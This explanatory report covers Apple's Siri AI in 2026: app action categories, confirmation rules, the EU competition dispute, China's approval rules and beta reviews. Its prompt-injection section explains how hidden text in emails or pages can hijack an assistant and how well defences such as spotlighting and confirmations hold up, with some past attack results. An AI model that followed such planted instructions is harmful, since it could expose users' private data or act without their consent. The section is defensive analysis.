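Apple's *App schema domains* lists twelve kinds of app whose actions can work with Siri AI: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos and reminders. Apps of any kind can also use a thirteenth category, which covers searching in an app and opening its content.

The table gives examples from Apple's documentation and developer sessions. CometCal and CosmoTunes are sample apps.

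| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Mail | "Archive emails from Nancy" |
| Messages | "Mark the message from the lawyer as unread" |
| Reminders | "Set the due date for this reminder to tomorrow" |
| Calendar | "Cancel my expedition next week in CometCal" |
| Audio | "Play my WWDC playlist in CosmoTunes" |
| Maps | Adding a stop to a journey already under way |
| Search in any app | "Search for mountains" |

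Apple's own apps support most of the same kinds of actions. The June announcement gave examples involving email, photos and notes, but not a complete list.

Eight more categories work only in Shortcuts: books, web browsers, journals, presentations, document readers, spreadsheets, whiteboards and word processors. A user can build an automation that edits a document in another company's word processor, but Siri AI can't discover the editing action by itself. Banking, shopping and ride-hailing have no category.

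The limited categories frustrated many developers. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah wanted people to be able to use Siri to create a tag and add it to a contact, but found no schema for either action. Another developer in the thread pointed to Apple's own sample code, which includes a hiking app with an entity for trails. No category covers trails, so users can't use Siri AI to compare routes in the app. In *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri*, one developer complained that the categories fit the apps Apple ships with its systems, and another said the categories had barely changed in two years.

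Apple's engineers advised developers to adopt whatever fits their app, even partially. A time-tracking app, for instance, can use the timer schemas. An Apple engineer explained in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* that it can also offer up to ten actions through App Shortcuts, an older feature.

That seems to contradict a developer in zulfishah's thread, who understood from Apple's question-and-answer session that Siri can only take actions that follow a schema. The discrepancy is probably because App Shortcuts depend on phrases the developer writes in advance. Siri can use them to start an action in a hiking app, but the user has to say something close to one of those phrases, much as with the older Siri.

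### Gmail, WhatsApp and the other large apps

The New York Times looked at several large apps with a test version of Siri AI in early September 2026. The Star republished the article as *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026). The last column compares the Times's findings with Apple's categories.

| App | What Siri AI could do | Category for the app's main purpose |
|---|---|---|
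| WhatsApp | Nothing with messages, because it had no access | Messages |
| Gmail | The app had no support for Siri AI | Mail |
| Amazon | Open the app and search for paper towels, but not order them | None |
| Uber and Lyft | Call for a ride, using actions set up for the older Siri | None |

WhatsApp and Gmail fit Apple's categories, so Meta and Google had either decided against adding support or not yet added it. Both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. Amazon's case is less clear. The article presents its support as minimal, but the general category only allows opening an app and searching in it, and Apple offers no schema for placing an order.

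Apple had tried to involve these companies early. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing the new Siri with Uber, AllTrails, Threads, Temu, Amazon, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and a few games, according to MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025). After a year of testing, WhatsApp had evidently still not joined. AllTrails is a hiking app, so it lacks a matching category, as Apple's sample does.

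Large companies have a commercial reason to wait before integrating their apps with Siri AI. Google already lets people find emails by talking to Gemini inside Gmail, and Amazon promotes its own assistant, Alexa+. If customers get used to asking Siri AI instead, these companies lose some direct contact with them. Eric Seufert, a mobile advertising analyst, expected developers to ask how much integration would "whittle away" at their relationship with the consumer.

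Developers may also worry about fees. Before WWDC, Bloomberg reported that some of the world's largest app companies were hesitating because Apple had not ruled out charging for the integration later, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple Siri App Integration iOS 27 Faces Developer Fee Uncertainty*. A company that redesigns its app around Siri AI would find it hard to refuse a fee.

Smaller developers stand to gain more, since Siri AI can bring people to an app they rarely open. But it could also make it harder for those developers to add and charge for their own AI features, according to The Star. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, objected to AI assistants because a security breach could expose people's private conversations.

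Apple can offer developers little besides the prospect of a more helpful app. David Barnard of RevenueCat, a company that helps apps manage subscriptions, expected a "spectrum", with some developers letting Siri AI only open their apps and others integrating it deeply. This variation is confusing for users. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought that people who don't know what will work end up not trying. Someone whose family uses WhatsApp may conclude that Siri AI can't handle messages, although it can in Apple's own app.

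### What changed for developers in 2026

Apple introduced the schemas in 2024 and added related tools at WWDC 2026, including the onscreen labels. According to Cassinelli's *WWDC26 Sessions*, an action can now also run for more than 30 seconds, which helps with jobs such as exporting a long video.

Developers also got a way to test an action without involving Siri. Apple recommends testing in four stages:

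1. Run the action in isolation, with chosen inputs, to check the app's own code.
2. Try it in Shortcuts, to see whether its inputs make sense to a person.
3. Search in Spotlight, to check that the system can find the app's content.
4. Ask Siri AI in ordinary language.

If Siri AI moves the wrong event, the earlier tests help the developer tell whether the mistake came from the app, the index or the model. But labelling the content, adopting every required schema and running the tests is a fair amount of work for a small team to put into one feature.

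Apple also made it easier to build a separate assistant inside an app. *What's new in AI & machine learning* explains that Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to the company's on-device model, now also works with outside models such as Claude and Gemini. Apps with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads can use an Apple model on Private Cloud Compute. A new framework, Evaluations, lets developers check whether a model calls the right tools in the right order.

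These tools partly address the worry that Siri AI leaves no room for an app's own AI features. One developer on Apple's forum suggested building an agent into the app and having Siri AI pass requests to it through the messaging schemas. This could get around the missing categories, but the developer had not tested it.

### When Siri AI asks first

Before running an action, the system decides whether to ask the user for confirmation. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a WWDC session, explains that each schema includes information about possible harm, and that an app's action inherits this information automatically. The system uses it, along with the current situation, to judge the overall risk. If the risk is high, Siri AI asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines.

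Actions that delete things, send data elsewhere or change shared content count as riskier. In another session, Apple gave a calendar example in which Siri may change a private event without asking, but may ask before changing a lunch that other people are attending. It can also confirm before cancelling an event.

Apple says only "may", and it hasn't published a list of actions that always need confirmation. Whether an action needs confirmation sometimes depends on context. Apple's engineers said it would be unsafe to exempt all new timers from confirmation, because even an action that looks harmless can carry text from an untrustworthy source.

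Siri AI assumes that an app's content is private to the user unless the developer marks it as shared. If Bandstand's developer forgot to mark the rehearsal as shared, Siri AI might move it for the whole band without asking.

Siri AI may also ask the user to clarify a request, which is separate from asking for confirmation. If the user knows two people called Priya, it may ask which one should get the message. An app can ask questions too, such as what to call a second timer when one is already running, though Apple advises developers to do this sparingly.

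Some actions also require an unlocked phone, since anyone holding a locked one may be able to talk to Siri. Each schema has a default rule about whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make the rule stricter for their own app, but Xcode rejects attempts to weaken it. The system can also ask for permission when a request needs a kind of data that Siri has not used before.

These rules make Siri AI less autonomous than the keynote demonstrations might suggest. In the World Cup demonstration, for example, Scientific American reports only that Siri "prepared to send" the invitation to a group chat. One extra tap is a minor inconvenience when sending an invitation, but a person who confirms twenty routine, harmless actions a day may stop reading the confirmation prompts.

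### Prompt injection

Confirmations protect users from the model's mistakes and from other people's attempts to control it. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email as parts of the same input. It has learned to follow instructions in text, but has no completely reliable way to tell whose instructions they are. **Prompt injection** happens when an AI system treats text hidden in a message, page or file as an instruction. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text comes from material the model reads for the user.

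The older Siri had little exposure to this risk because it didn't choose its actions by reading people's emails, but Siri AI has to read them to be useful. Willison, whose writing on the subject Apple's engineers cite, argues that the danger is greatest when a system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Siri AI has all three, and Apple broadens the last to any action with side effects, since deleting a photo can do harm without sending anything.

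Private Cloud Compute prevents outsiders from reading data on the server, but it doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant that has been misled already has legitimate access to the data.

In March 2025, Willison guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security might have caused the first delay. Nothing has confirmed this. The unreliable results would have been enough on their own to stop the release, but a more reliable Siri would still have needed protection against hostile text.

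Apple says it combines several defences, which it divides into two kinds. Deterministic defences work the same way whatever the model outputs. They include confirmations and the rule that some actions require an unlocked phone. Apple recommends these as the baseline because engineers can check exactly what they guarantee.

Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed. The main example is spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources so that the model treats it as untrusted. Apple's engineers named spotlighting and confirmation prompts when a developer asked how they protect Siri AI. They also acknowledged in the security session that hostile text can defeat spotlighting. Because an attacker can try many times, even a defence that works 99% of the time can eventually fail.

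The written summary in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the engineers' spoken answer. It describes Apple as "treating untrusted content as data, not instructions", which sounds like a strict separation. The spoken answer suggests that Apple marks the content and the model usually follows the marking. In the security session, Apple called prompt injection an active area of research and told developers to reduce the risk, but did not promise that they could eliminate it.

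Fixed schemas probably improve security too, though their narrow categories annoy developers. A misled model can choose only among actions that apps have declared, and the system assesses each one before it runs. An agent that can press any button on the screen is harder to contain. However, the schemas cover mail and messages, two of the most sensitive kinds of data.

Researchers have said more about the general risk than about Siri AI. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that the challenge is "the chain of permissions and actions" connecting a model to many apps. In June, the magazine reported that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

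The closest results come from other systems. In 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that could expose private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it. Researchers at RSAC reported a 76% success rate in 100 attempts to manipulate Apple's earlier on-device model, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4, according to Fox News. That rate can't be applied to Siri AI, which uses newer models and checks many actions before running them. Apple hasn't said how often hostile text gets past those defences.

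## The European Union and China: why Siri AI was withheld

Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union, citing the danger of hijacked assistants. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), a statement from the day of the keynote, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access to their systems on equal terms. Siri AI's availability in the EU depends on the device.

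| Device | Siri AI in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPad | Withheld | The DMA's rules for gatekeepers cover iOS and iPadOS |
| Apple Watch | Withheld | It needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac and Vision Pro | Available | Those rules do not cover macOS or visionOS |

On the affected devices, people in the 27 member states do not get the Siri app, the new writing tools, Siri mode in the Camera app or the expanded Visual Intelligence. According to MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), Apple's initial release also excluded China, where generative AI services need government approval.

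### What the DMA requires

The DMA applies only to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as gatekeepers, and only for particular products. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's as the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the Mac and Vision Pro are not part of the dispute because their systems are not on that list.

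The rule at issue is Article 6(7), on interoperability. Apple must let other companies use, free of charge, any hardware or software feature of iOS that its own services can use. Apple may limit this access to protect the integrity of the system, but only with "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures, which it must justify. The Commission applies the article to AI built into a designated operating system.

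The European Commission has not published a list of what Apple would have to open for Siri AI, but it has published one for Google. On 16 July 2026, it decided how Google must open Android to assistants that compete with Gemini. That decision binds only Google, but the Commission was interpreting the same article, so it is the best available guide to what Apple would face. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features in four groups. The right-hand column below adds the closest parts of Siri AI.

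| Group | What Google must open | Closest part of Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | The home button and the wake word | The side button and "Hey Siri" |
| Context | App data stored on the device, screen contents, sensors | The Spotlight index and onscreen awareness |
| Actions | Actions that apps declare, system settings, automated use of the screen | App Intents |
| Resources | On-device models and running in the background | AFM 3 Core and Core Advanced |

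One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Apple's 2024 request about Mom's flight. In it, a user's partner sends a message asking for a flight number, and the assistant finds it in the user's email and shows it. Under the decision, any assistant the user has installed and given permission should be able to do this on Android.

### Apple's argument

Apple's reasoning has five steps:

1. As soon as Apple launches Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, the DMA entitles any other assistant to the same abilities.
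2. EU regulators interpret this as nearly unlimited access. An assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it does.
3. Attackers can hijack AI systems, for example through prompt injection, and could use this access to steal passwords and photos or to alter files.
4. Other assistants should therefore go through an intermediary, which Apple calls the Trusted System Agent.
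5. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce this intermediary gradually over 18 months.

The Commission rejected the plan, and Apple says it rejected every other proposal too.

Apple has said little about how the Trusted System Agent would work. The agent would let other assistants "safely access the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) adds that Apple's proposal would limit the data those assistants could access.

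Suppose a user asks a rival assistant for the booking number of their hotel in Lisbon. With direct access, the assistant could search the phone's index and send everything it found to its own company's servers. With an intermediary, it might only request the booking number. Apple's software would then run the search, return the one relevant email, and ask the user before letting the assistant send anything. This is a guess at the design, but it fits Apple's description and resembles how the system orchestrator already mediates between apps.

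An intermediary like this could contain a hijacked assistant fairly well, but it would also let Apple decide how much information its competitors receive. If Siri AI's model received the ten best matches from the index and a rival's model received only one, the rival would give worse answers, and its users would probably blame the rival.

### The Commission's answer

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied at a press briefing the next day. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA prohibits the company from introducing new products. He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption and said that no other AI agent would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time. He compared the Commission to a police officer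 who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

In an article that questions the DMA's benefits, Euronews (2026) also quotes Regnier as saying at the briefing that it was not for gatekeepers to decide "who gets to innovate in Europe". The Commission later added in its questions and answers that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in the emerging AI sector. It wants to prevent that because competition is much harder to restore once most people have settled on one assistant.

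The two sides also disagree about what Apple offered. Apple says it designed a solution. Regnier said that Apple was "unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and security standards, which could mean that it tried and failed. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* quotes a spokesperson's statement that Apple "did not develop proposals" for solutions that complied with the DMA.

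These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Apple apparently presented a plan to provide equal access later, while the Commission recognises only plans that provide it from the day Siri AI launches. The Commission therefore regards a design that would take 18 months to arrive as an exemption, even if Apple promises equal access afterwards.

Outsiders can't check this against the documents. Michael Biehler, a German citizen, asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple and its assessments of the Trusted System Agent, but the Commission refused (Biehler, 2026, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*).

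### How well each side's case holds up

Regnier's statement that nothing in the DMA prohibits the launch is correct but incomplete. Apple can't lawfully launch Siri AI until it meets the law's interoperability condition, so the DMA did contribute to the delay. But the obligations have applied to iOS since March 2024, three months before Apple first showed the more personal Siri, so Apple had more than two years to design the assistant with equal access in mind. It spent much of that time trying to get Siri to work at all, which explains the missing interoperability but doesn't make the Commission responsible for it.

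Apple's decision to release Siri AI on the Mac in the EU suggests that the EU's privacy rules are not what keeps it off the iPhone, because they apply to Macs as well. It also weakens the claim that powerful third-party assistants are too dangerous to allow. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that macOS is relatively unrestricted. A Mac user can already give another company's app permission to read most of their files, record the screen and control other programs. Apple warns users about these permissions but still offers them.

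The Mac comparison has limits because Apple built the iPhone around much stricter separation between apps, and many people rely on that when they install an app without thinking much about it. A phone also holds more of some kinds of sensitive data, such as location history and data in banking apps. Apple accepts the risk on the Mac, but that doesn't show the same permissions would be safe on a phone used by people who have never had to manage them.

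Apple's description of the access it would have to provide is harder to defend. Article 6(7) requires access to the features that Apple's own services use. Since Siri AI runs only actions that developers have declared, equal access should mean access to those same actions, not the ability to "execute actions across any app". Apple could presumably apply its rules about confirmations and locked phones to rivals' requests too. The Commission may have asked for more than Siri AI can do, but its correspondence with Apple is unpublished.

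Joswiak made a similar overstatement. He told the French site Numerama that a third party could read a user's messages, delete their photos and act in their apps "without you knowing or consenting", as quoted by Pixel Envy. The Commission says such access would require the user's consent. But Joswiak has a point, because someone who lets an assistant read their mail has not agreed to whatever a malicious email might then trick it into doing.

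That risk is a better reason to require safeguards from every assistant with deep access to a phone than to limit that access to Siri AI, which attackers can target with the same hidden instructions. Apple's best argument for treating assistants differently is that most rivals have no equivalent of Private Cloud Compute and run ordinary servers that can store requests. Users can consent to that storage, but their emails also contain text written by friends and colleagues who were never asked for consent.

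Whether the DMA allows Apple to act on such concerns is less doubtful now than it was in June. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, compares the Android decision with an earlier one about connecting other companies' watches and headphones to iPhones. In the earlier decision, the Commission wrote that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access and had accepted only integrity. It added that Apple could not exclude others merely because they are not Apple and "therefore cannot be trusted".

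The Commission was more flexible with Google in July. For five of the 11 features, Google may restrict access to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards:

- access to app data stored on the device,
- suggestions based on the user's context,
- actions that apps declare,
- control of system settings,
- automated use of the screen.

The first three cover most of what makes Siri AI useful. Google and independent organisations will certify the assistants, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users.

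The Wolters Kluwer analysis criticises this for contradicting the earlier decision. It argues that vague criteria give Google too much control over its competitors and are hard for the Commission to supervise. It also suggests that the Commission probably changed its approach because it sees AI agents as riskier than headphones, a view close to what Apple had been arguing.

The certification scheme was not in the Commission's draft of April 2026, so Apple's complaint about missing protections was stronger on 8 June than it has been since 16 July. If the Commission treated Apple the same way, Apple could check rival assistants for weaknesses before giving them access to users' messages, but could not refuse those that passed.

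### What Apple gains from a delay

If Siri AI had launched in September 2026, the 18-month plan would have left rivals without full equal access until March 2028. Assistants become more useful as people learn what they can ask and as developers adapt their apps, so by then many iPhone owners might have had little reason to try another assistant.

However, the Commission gave Google a fairly long time to comply too. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features, more than 12 months after the decision and 18 months after the proceedings began. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Gemini is already on Android phones, and the Commission has not said that Google must withdraw Gemini's exclusive features in the meantime.

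The two cases differ legally because the Commission was dealing with an existing Google product, while Apple wanted advance approval for a period of unequal access. Google's deadlines do not formally excuse it from the law. But for a company that makes a competing assistant, the practical result is much the same, and Apple could reasonably ask why a wait is acceptable on Android but not on the iPhone.

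Apple gives up the head start by withholding Siri AI completely, but it gains some bargaining power because European customers who paid full price for an iPhone may blame the EU. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the tone of Apple's statement as more remarkable than the delay and interprets it as an early attempt to shift responsibility to the EU. Apple may also want to avoid a precedent that other governments could copy.

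The tactic of withholding Siri AI gives Europeans one less reason to buy new iPhones. The effect was probably small at first, since Siri AI launched only in English, but it grows as Apple adds French, German and other languages. Pixel Envy doubted that many Europeans would be upset, given Apple's record with Apple Intelligence since 2024.

Apple also cited the DMA in June 2024, when it said Apple Intelligence would not come to EU iPhones that year. It released the features there in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch. That precedent makes an eventual agreement on Siri AI plausible, but the earlier features raised fewer questions about giving other companies access to messages and apps.

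### The talks since June

Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy, discussed the dispute in a video call on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest, on which the work continues" (MacRumors, 2026, citing the Financial Times). The tone was friendlier than three weeks earlier, when Federighi accused the regulators of refusing to engage constructively. Neither side announced a proposal or a date.

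In the version of its Q&A available in August, the Commission wrote that it would keep discussing a safe and compliant solution with Apple. Apple then released iOS 27 in the EU without Siri AI.

Ternus, Cook's successor, has not changed Apple's public position. In Berlin on 8 December, he said that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone but would stand by its principles, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026). Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU that day, three months after its release elsewhere.

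The Commission mentions no formal proceedings against Apple over Siri AI in its questions and answers, and it is hard to see what grounds there would be for any. Apple must give rivals the same access that its own service has, and Siri AI has no access to EU iPhones while it is unavailable on them.

Apple would face legal risk if it launched Siri AI without giving others equal access. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $42 billion for Apple based on its 2025 sales. Actual fines have been far lower. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for its App Store rules.

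The Commission could instead open specification proceedings, as it did with Google. These would give Apple the detailed rules it needs to build a compliant system, and perhaps a certification scheme like Google's. Such proceedings do not decide whether a company has broken the law, and they carry no fines. The proceedings against Google took just under six months.

A legal agreement might not bring a quick release. In June, Apple told Numerama that none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors, according to Pixel Envy. In a statement that week, Apple had promised to "continue working to bring these features to the European Union". Both statements can be true if the work then consisted of talks. But if Apple needs 18 months to build the Trusted System Agent and has not started, every month of negotiation pushes back the earliest date for full equal access.

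### Developers in the EU

Apple's restriction also prevents developers in the EU from testing or using the new Siri AI features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, even if most of their customers live elsewhere. They can still test in Shortcuts and Spotlight, and can try Siri AI on a Mac if the app has a Mac version, though most of their customers would use it on a different device.

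Apple's wording leaves some doubt about whether apps made in the EU will work with Siri AI for users elsewhere. A developer asked about users in the United States on Apple's forum (Bruno, in *Is Siri AI unavailable to users or developers in European Union (EU)?*). The technical design seems to allow it, because the app's declared actions run on the customer's phone. But the developer would have to release the feature without trying it, or ask someone outside the EU to test it.

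Other European developers would benefit from the Commission's position. The French AI company Mistral, for example, can offer an iPhone app today, but the app can't work with a user's mail, screen and other apps the way Siri AI does. With equal access, Mistral could compete with Siri AI on those tasks.

### China's approval process

China regulates generative AI under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, these requirements cover general-purpose chatbots and assistants.

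The assessment mostly concerns content. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company has to sample its training data and leave out any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then tests the model with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The limit on refusing legitimate questions prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything vaguely political.

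Getting Siri AI approved in mainland China is hard because Apple built its models with Google, which does not offer Gemini there. In November 2024, the Financial Times reported that a senior Chinese official had warned that foreign companies without a local partner would face a "difficult and long process".

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Bloomberg reported that month that Apple planned to run its own models on the device and use Alibaba's software to filter their output to comply with government rules. Baidu, the search company, reportedly had a smaller role in Visual Intelligence. By June 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Chinese regulator was holding up Apple and Alibaba's application amid the trade conflict with the United States.

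Those reports concerned the earlier Apple Intelligence features. It is unclear whether the same arrangement covers Siri AI, or how far any approval had progressed by December 2026. Siri AI also writes answers on servers and uses current information from the web, so filtering the output of a small model on the phone would not be enough. Apple would need approved models and acceptable sources for those answers too.

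Private Cloud Compute could cause a further problem. The 2023 rules require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to keep records and report to the authorities. Because of how these servers are designed, Apple could detect little illegal use and would have no records to hand over. It could ask the regulator to accept this, or run the Chinese version on a partner's servers with weaker privacy.

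## June to September 2026: what testers of the iOS 27 betas found

Testers outside the EU and China could use Siri AI in English from 8 June 2026, when Apple released the first beta of iOS 27 to developers. For the first time, reviewers could ask the new Siri their own questions about their messages and mail on their own phones.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it changed for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
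| 8 June | First developer beta | Developers could join a waiting list |
| 6 July | Third beta for Apple Watch | Siri AI and the Siri app arrived on the watch |
| 13 July | First public beta | Anyone with a supported device could try it |
| 14 September | iOS 27 | General release, with Siri AI still labelled a beta |

The public beta was free and needed no developer account, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI, iPhone speed upgrades* (2026). It was the same software as the third developer beta. Apple released at least eight betas, and in late August MacRumors wrote that the company was still refining Siri AI.

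Testers who installed the first beta had to join a waiting list for Siri AI, according to iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*. They signed up in the Siri settings, kept the old Siri while they waited and got a notification when their turn came. iDrop's reviewer got access within days, and suspected that Apple used the list to protect its servers from a rush and to give phones time to build the new Spotlight index.

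WIRED's *Siri AI Hands On* reported that indexing took a little over a week on an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Some of the June reviews therefore tested Siri AI before it could search all of the user's data. Tom's Guide's *I spent 48 hours with Siri AI on macOS Golden Gate*, for example, covers only the first two days on a MacBook Air.

### The July reviews

The reviewers who published in July had mostly used Siri AI for weeks, so indexing should have been less of a problem.

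- Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) was among the most enthusiastic. The reviewer had used Siri AI every day for just over a month on an iPhone Air, starting with the first beta, and could no longer imagine using a phone without it.
- Dan Moren of Six Colors had also spent more than a month with the beta. Moren, in *First Look*, concluded that Siri AI largely delivers what Apple had promised, but listed misunderstandings and confident errors.
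- Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called Siri AI "practical but plain". The reviewer found it useful for everyday tasks and was a little disappointed by the lack of remarkable features.
- John Velasco wrote Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 public beta hands-on preview* (2026) after using the third developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro. Velasco called iOS 27 a redemption for Apple, but wanted Siri AI to do much more in other companies' apps.
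- Techlicious, in its review of the public beta, thought Siri was "finally good" and roughly on par with what Google had offered for a while. Its reviewer had used an iPhone 17 Pro since the first day of the beta. They still advised most people to wait for the finished version because of bugs and heavy battery use.
- Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was as positive as the title suggests after more than a month. Christoffel mostly uses AI as a replacement for web search and had no interest in comparing models.

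All six testers thought Siri AI was clearly better than the old Siri. They differed mainly in what else they compared it with and how much they expected it to do by itself.

### Finding personal information

This ability produced the most impressive results. Gizmodo's reviewer had never told Siri AI who their girlfriend was, but it used notes and old messages to work out which foods she liked, and added that she dislikes salad. It also found the details of a flight to London. Moren asked when a pool party was and who would be there. Siri AI found the date in a text message and identified a guest with an ambiguous name from the partner's name next to it.

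For Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026), D. Griffin Jones spent a week in June repeating Apple's keynote demonstrations with different questions. Siri AI found the email confirming a book order from the previous November. It also identified a dessert Jones had made for a party, but dated the party to six years earlier instead of the previous month.

Android Authority tested Siri AI and Gemini side by side on two phones. Siri AI found an upcoming event, but Gemini found nothing in its connected inbox, despite several attempts.

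The failures happened at different stages. The causes in the right-hand column are inferences, apart from the incomplete index, which iDrop's reviewer suggested.

| Request | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| When is the neighbour back from holiday? (Moren) | Found the right message, but said it gave no date | The model misread the text |
| When did a certain contact last call? (Techlicious) | Said there was no record, despite several recent calls | Siri AI could not search the call history properly |
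| How many computers are in this spreadsheet? (Cult of Mac) | Two, instead of 49 | The model received only part of the file |
| When did the reviewer's cat die? (iDrop News) | Wrong by several years | The index was incomplete |
| Show photos of the reviewer with their sisters (Gizmodo) | Named both sisters above an empty black space | A display bug |

Moren's example is the most worrying one about the model itself, because the search had worked and the date was in the message, so a better index would not have helped. The error about phone calls is also serious, since "there is no record" sounds like the result of a complete search. Techlicious reported it in a separate comparison of the old and new Siri over a couple of weeks, in which Siri AI also failed to find several completed reminders.

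Siri AI could not search the Gmail app, which the reviewers at Engadget and Techlicious both normally use for email. Engadget's reviewer had to use Apple's Mail app before Siri AI could find messages about deliveries. Neither the beta nor the phone caused this limit. Siri AI worked better for people who already keep their mail, notes and reminders in Apple's apps.

### Using the screen and the camera

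Reviewers had good results when they asked Siri AI to copy or summarise text on the screen. Velasco had it collect the hashtags from an Instagram post, which was tedious to do by hand. Moren opened a web page about a flight and had Siri AI add the flight to the calendar. In *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, for The Verge, Johnson (2026) was pleased that it could add a list of children's football games to the calendar from an email or a badly formatted flyer.

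Siri AI and Gemini did about equally well on this kind of request in Android Authority's test. Both correctly described an email thread that included a picture of a ticket, and Siri AI's answer was shorter.

Translation worked less smoothly. When Techlicious's reviewer asked Siri AI to translate a LinkedIn profile written mostly in Mandarin, it offered a button that opened Apple's Translate app, where the translation was ready.

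Identifying things in pictures was less reliable. When Engadget's reviewer photographed a pen, Siri AI named the brand and nib size, but it did not recognise a cup from Ikea. Gizmodo's reviewer photographed a video playing on a laptop, and Siri AI correctly named the actor. When Jones repeated Apple's demonstration of asking where an Instagram picture was taken, Siri AI confused a university arena in Athens, Ohio, with an art museum in Athens, Georgia. Both are brick buildings, so it seems to have combined a place name with a rough visual match.

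### Acting in apps

Reviewers agreed that Siri AI still did the old Siri's jobs well. Moren found that timers, reminders, music and smart-home controls worked no worse than before. Techlicious's reviewer turned on a 7:30 alarm, asked which others were set around then, and had Siri AI turn on the 7:33 and 7:36 alarms without having to repeat the times.

Siri AI sometimes fell just short of completing more ambitious requests. Gizmodo's reviewer asked it to find something their father would like and draft an email to their mother suggesting it as a gift. Siri AI found a note about AirPods and wrote the email, but did not address it to her. When Jones asked it to turn a party menu into a shopping list, it included minced beef for chilli but left out the beans, tomato sauce and onions.

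Others failed because the action was missing or did not work as described. Apple's list of actions included rotating a photo to the left. When Gizmodo's reviewer tried this, Siri AI opened the cropping tool and told them to rotate the photo themselves. It also did not open the screen showing the remaining storage, though it explained which menus to tap. Engadget's reviewer asked about other settings and got neither an action nor directions.

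*The New Siri AI* (Mayo, 2026), a blog post from about early August, gives an explanation that fits most of these cases. Benjamin Mayo found that Siri AI was fairly reliable when a developer had declared the necessary action and could not help when nobody had. This was also true of Apple's own apps and settings. Mayo contrasted this with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can move the mouse on a Mac and keep trying until they finish a job. The explanation does not fit the photo rotation, which failed even though Apple had listed that action.

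Reports on whether Siri AI works with other companies' messaging apps seem to conflict. In June, Stuff's *I’ve been using Apple Siri AI so here are my initial thoughts* said that Siri AI interacted with WhatsApp, and WIRED's reviewer could choose between Apple's Messages and Meta's Messenger when sending a text. The New York Times found in September that Siri AI had no access to WhatsApp messages. All three could be right, because Siri AI doesn't need to read or search existing messages to send a new one.

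### Web answers

Most reviewers found the web answers good enough to replace many ordinary searches. Mayo turned to Siri AI first for trivia because it was easier to reach than ChatGPT. Business Insider (2026) reported that Siri AI gave useful advice, based on local news, about commuting during a parade in New York.

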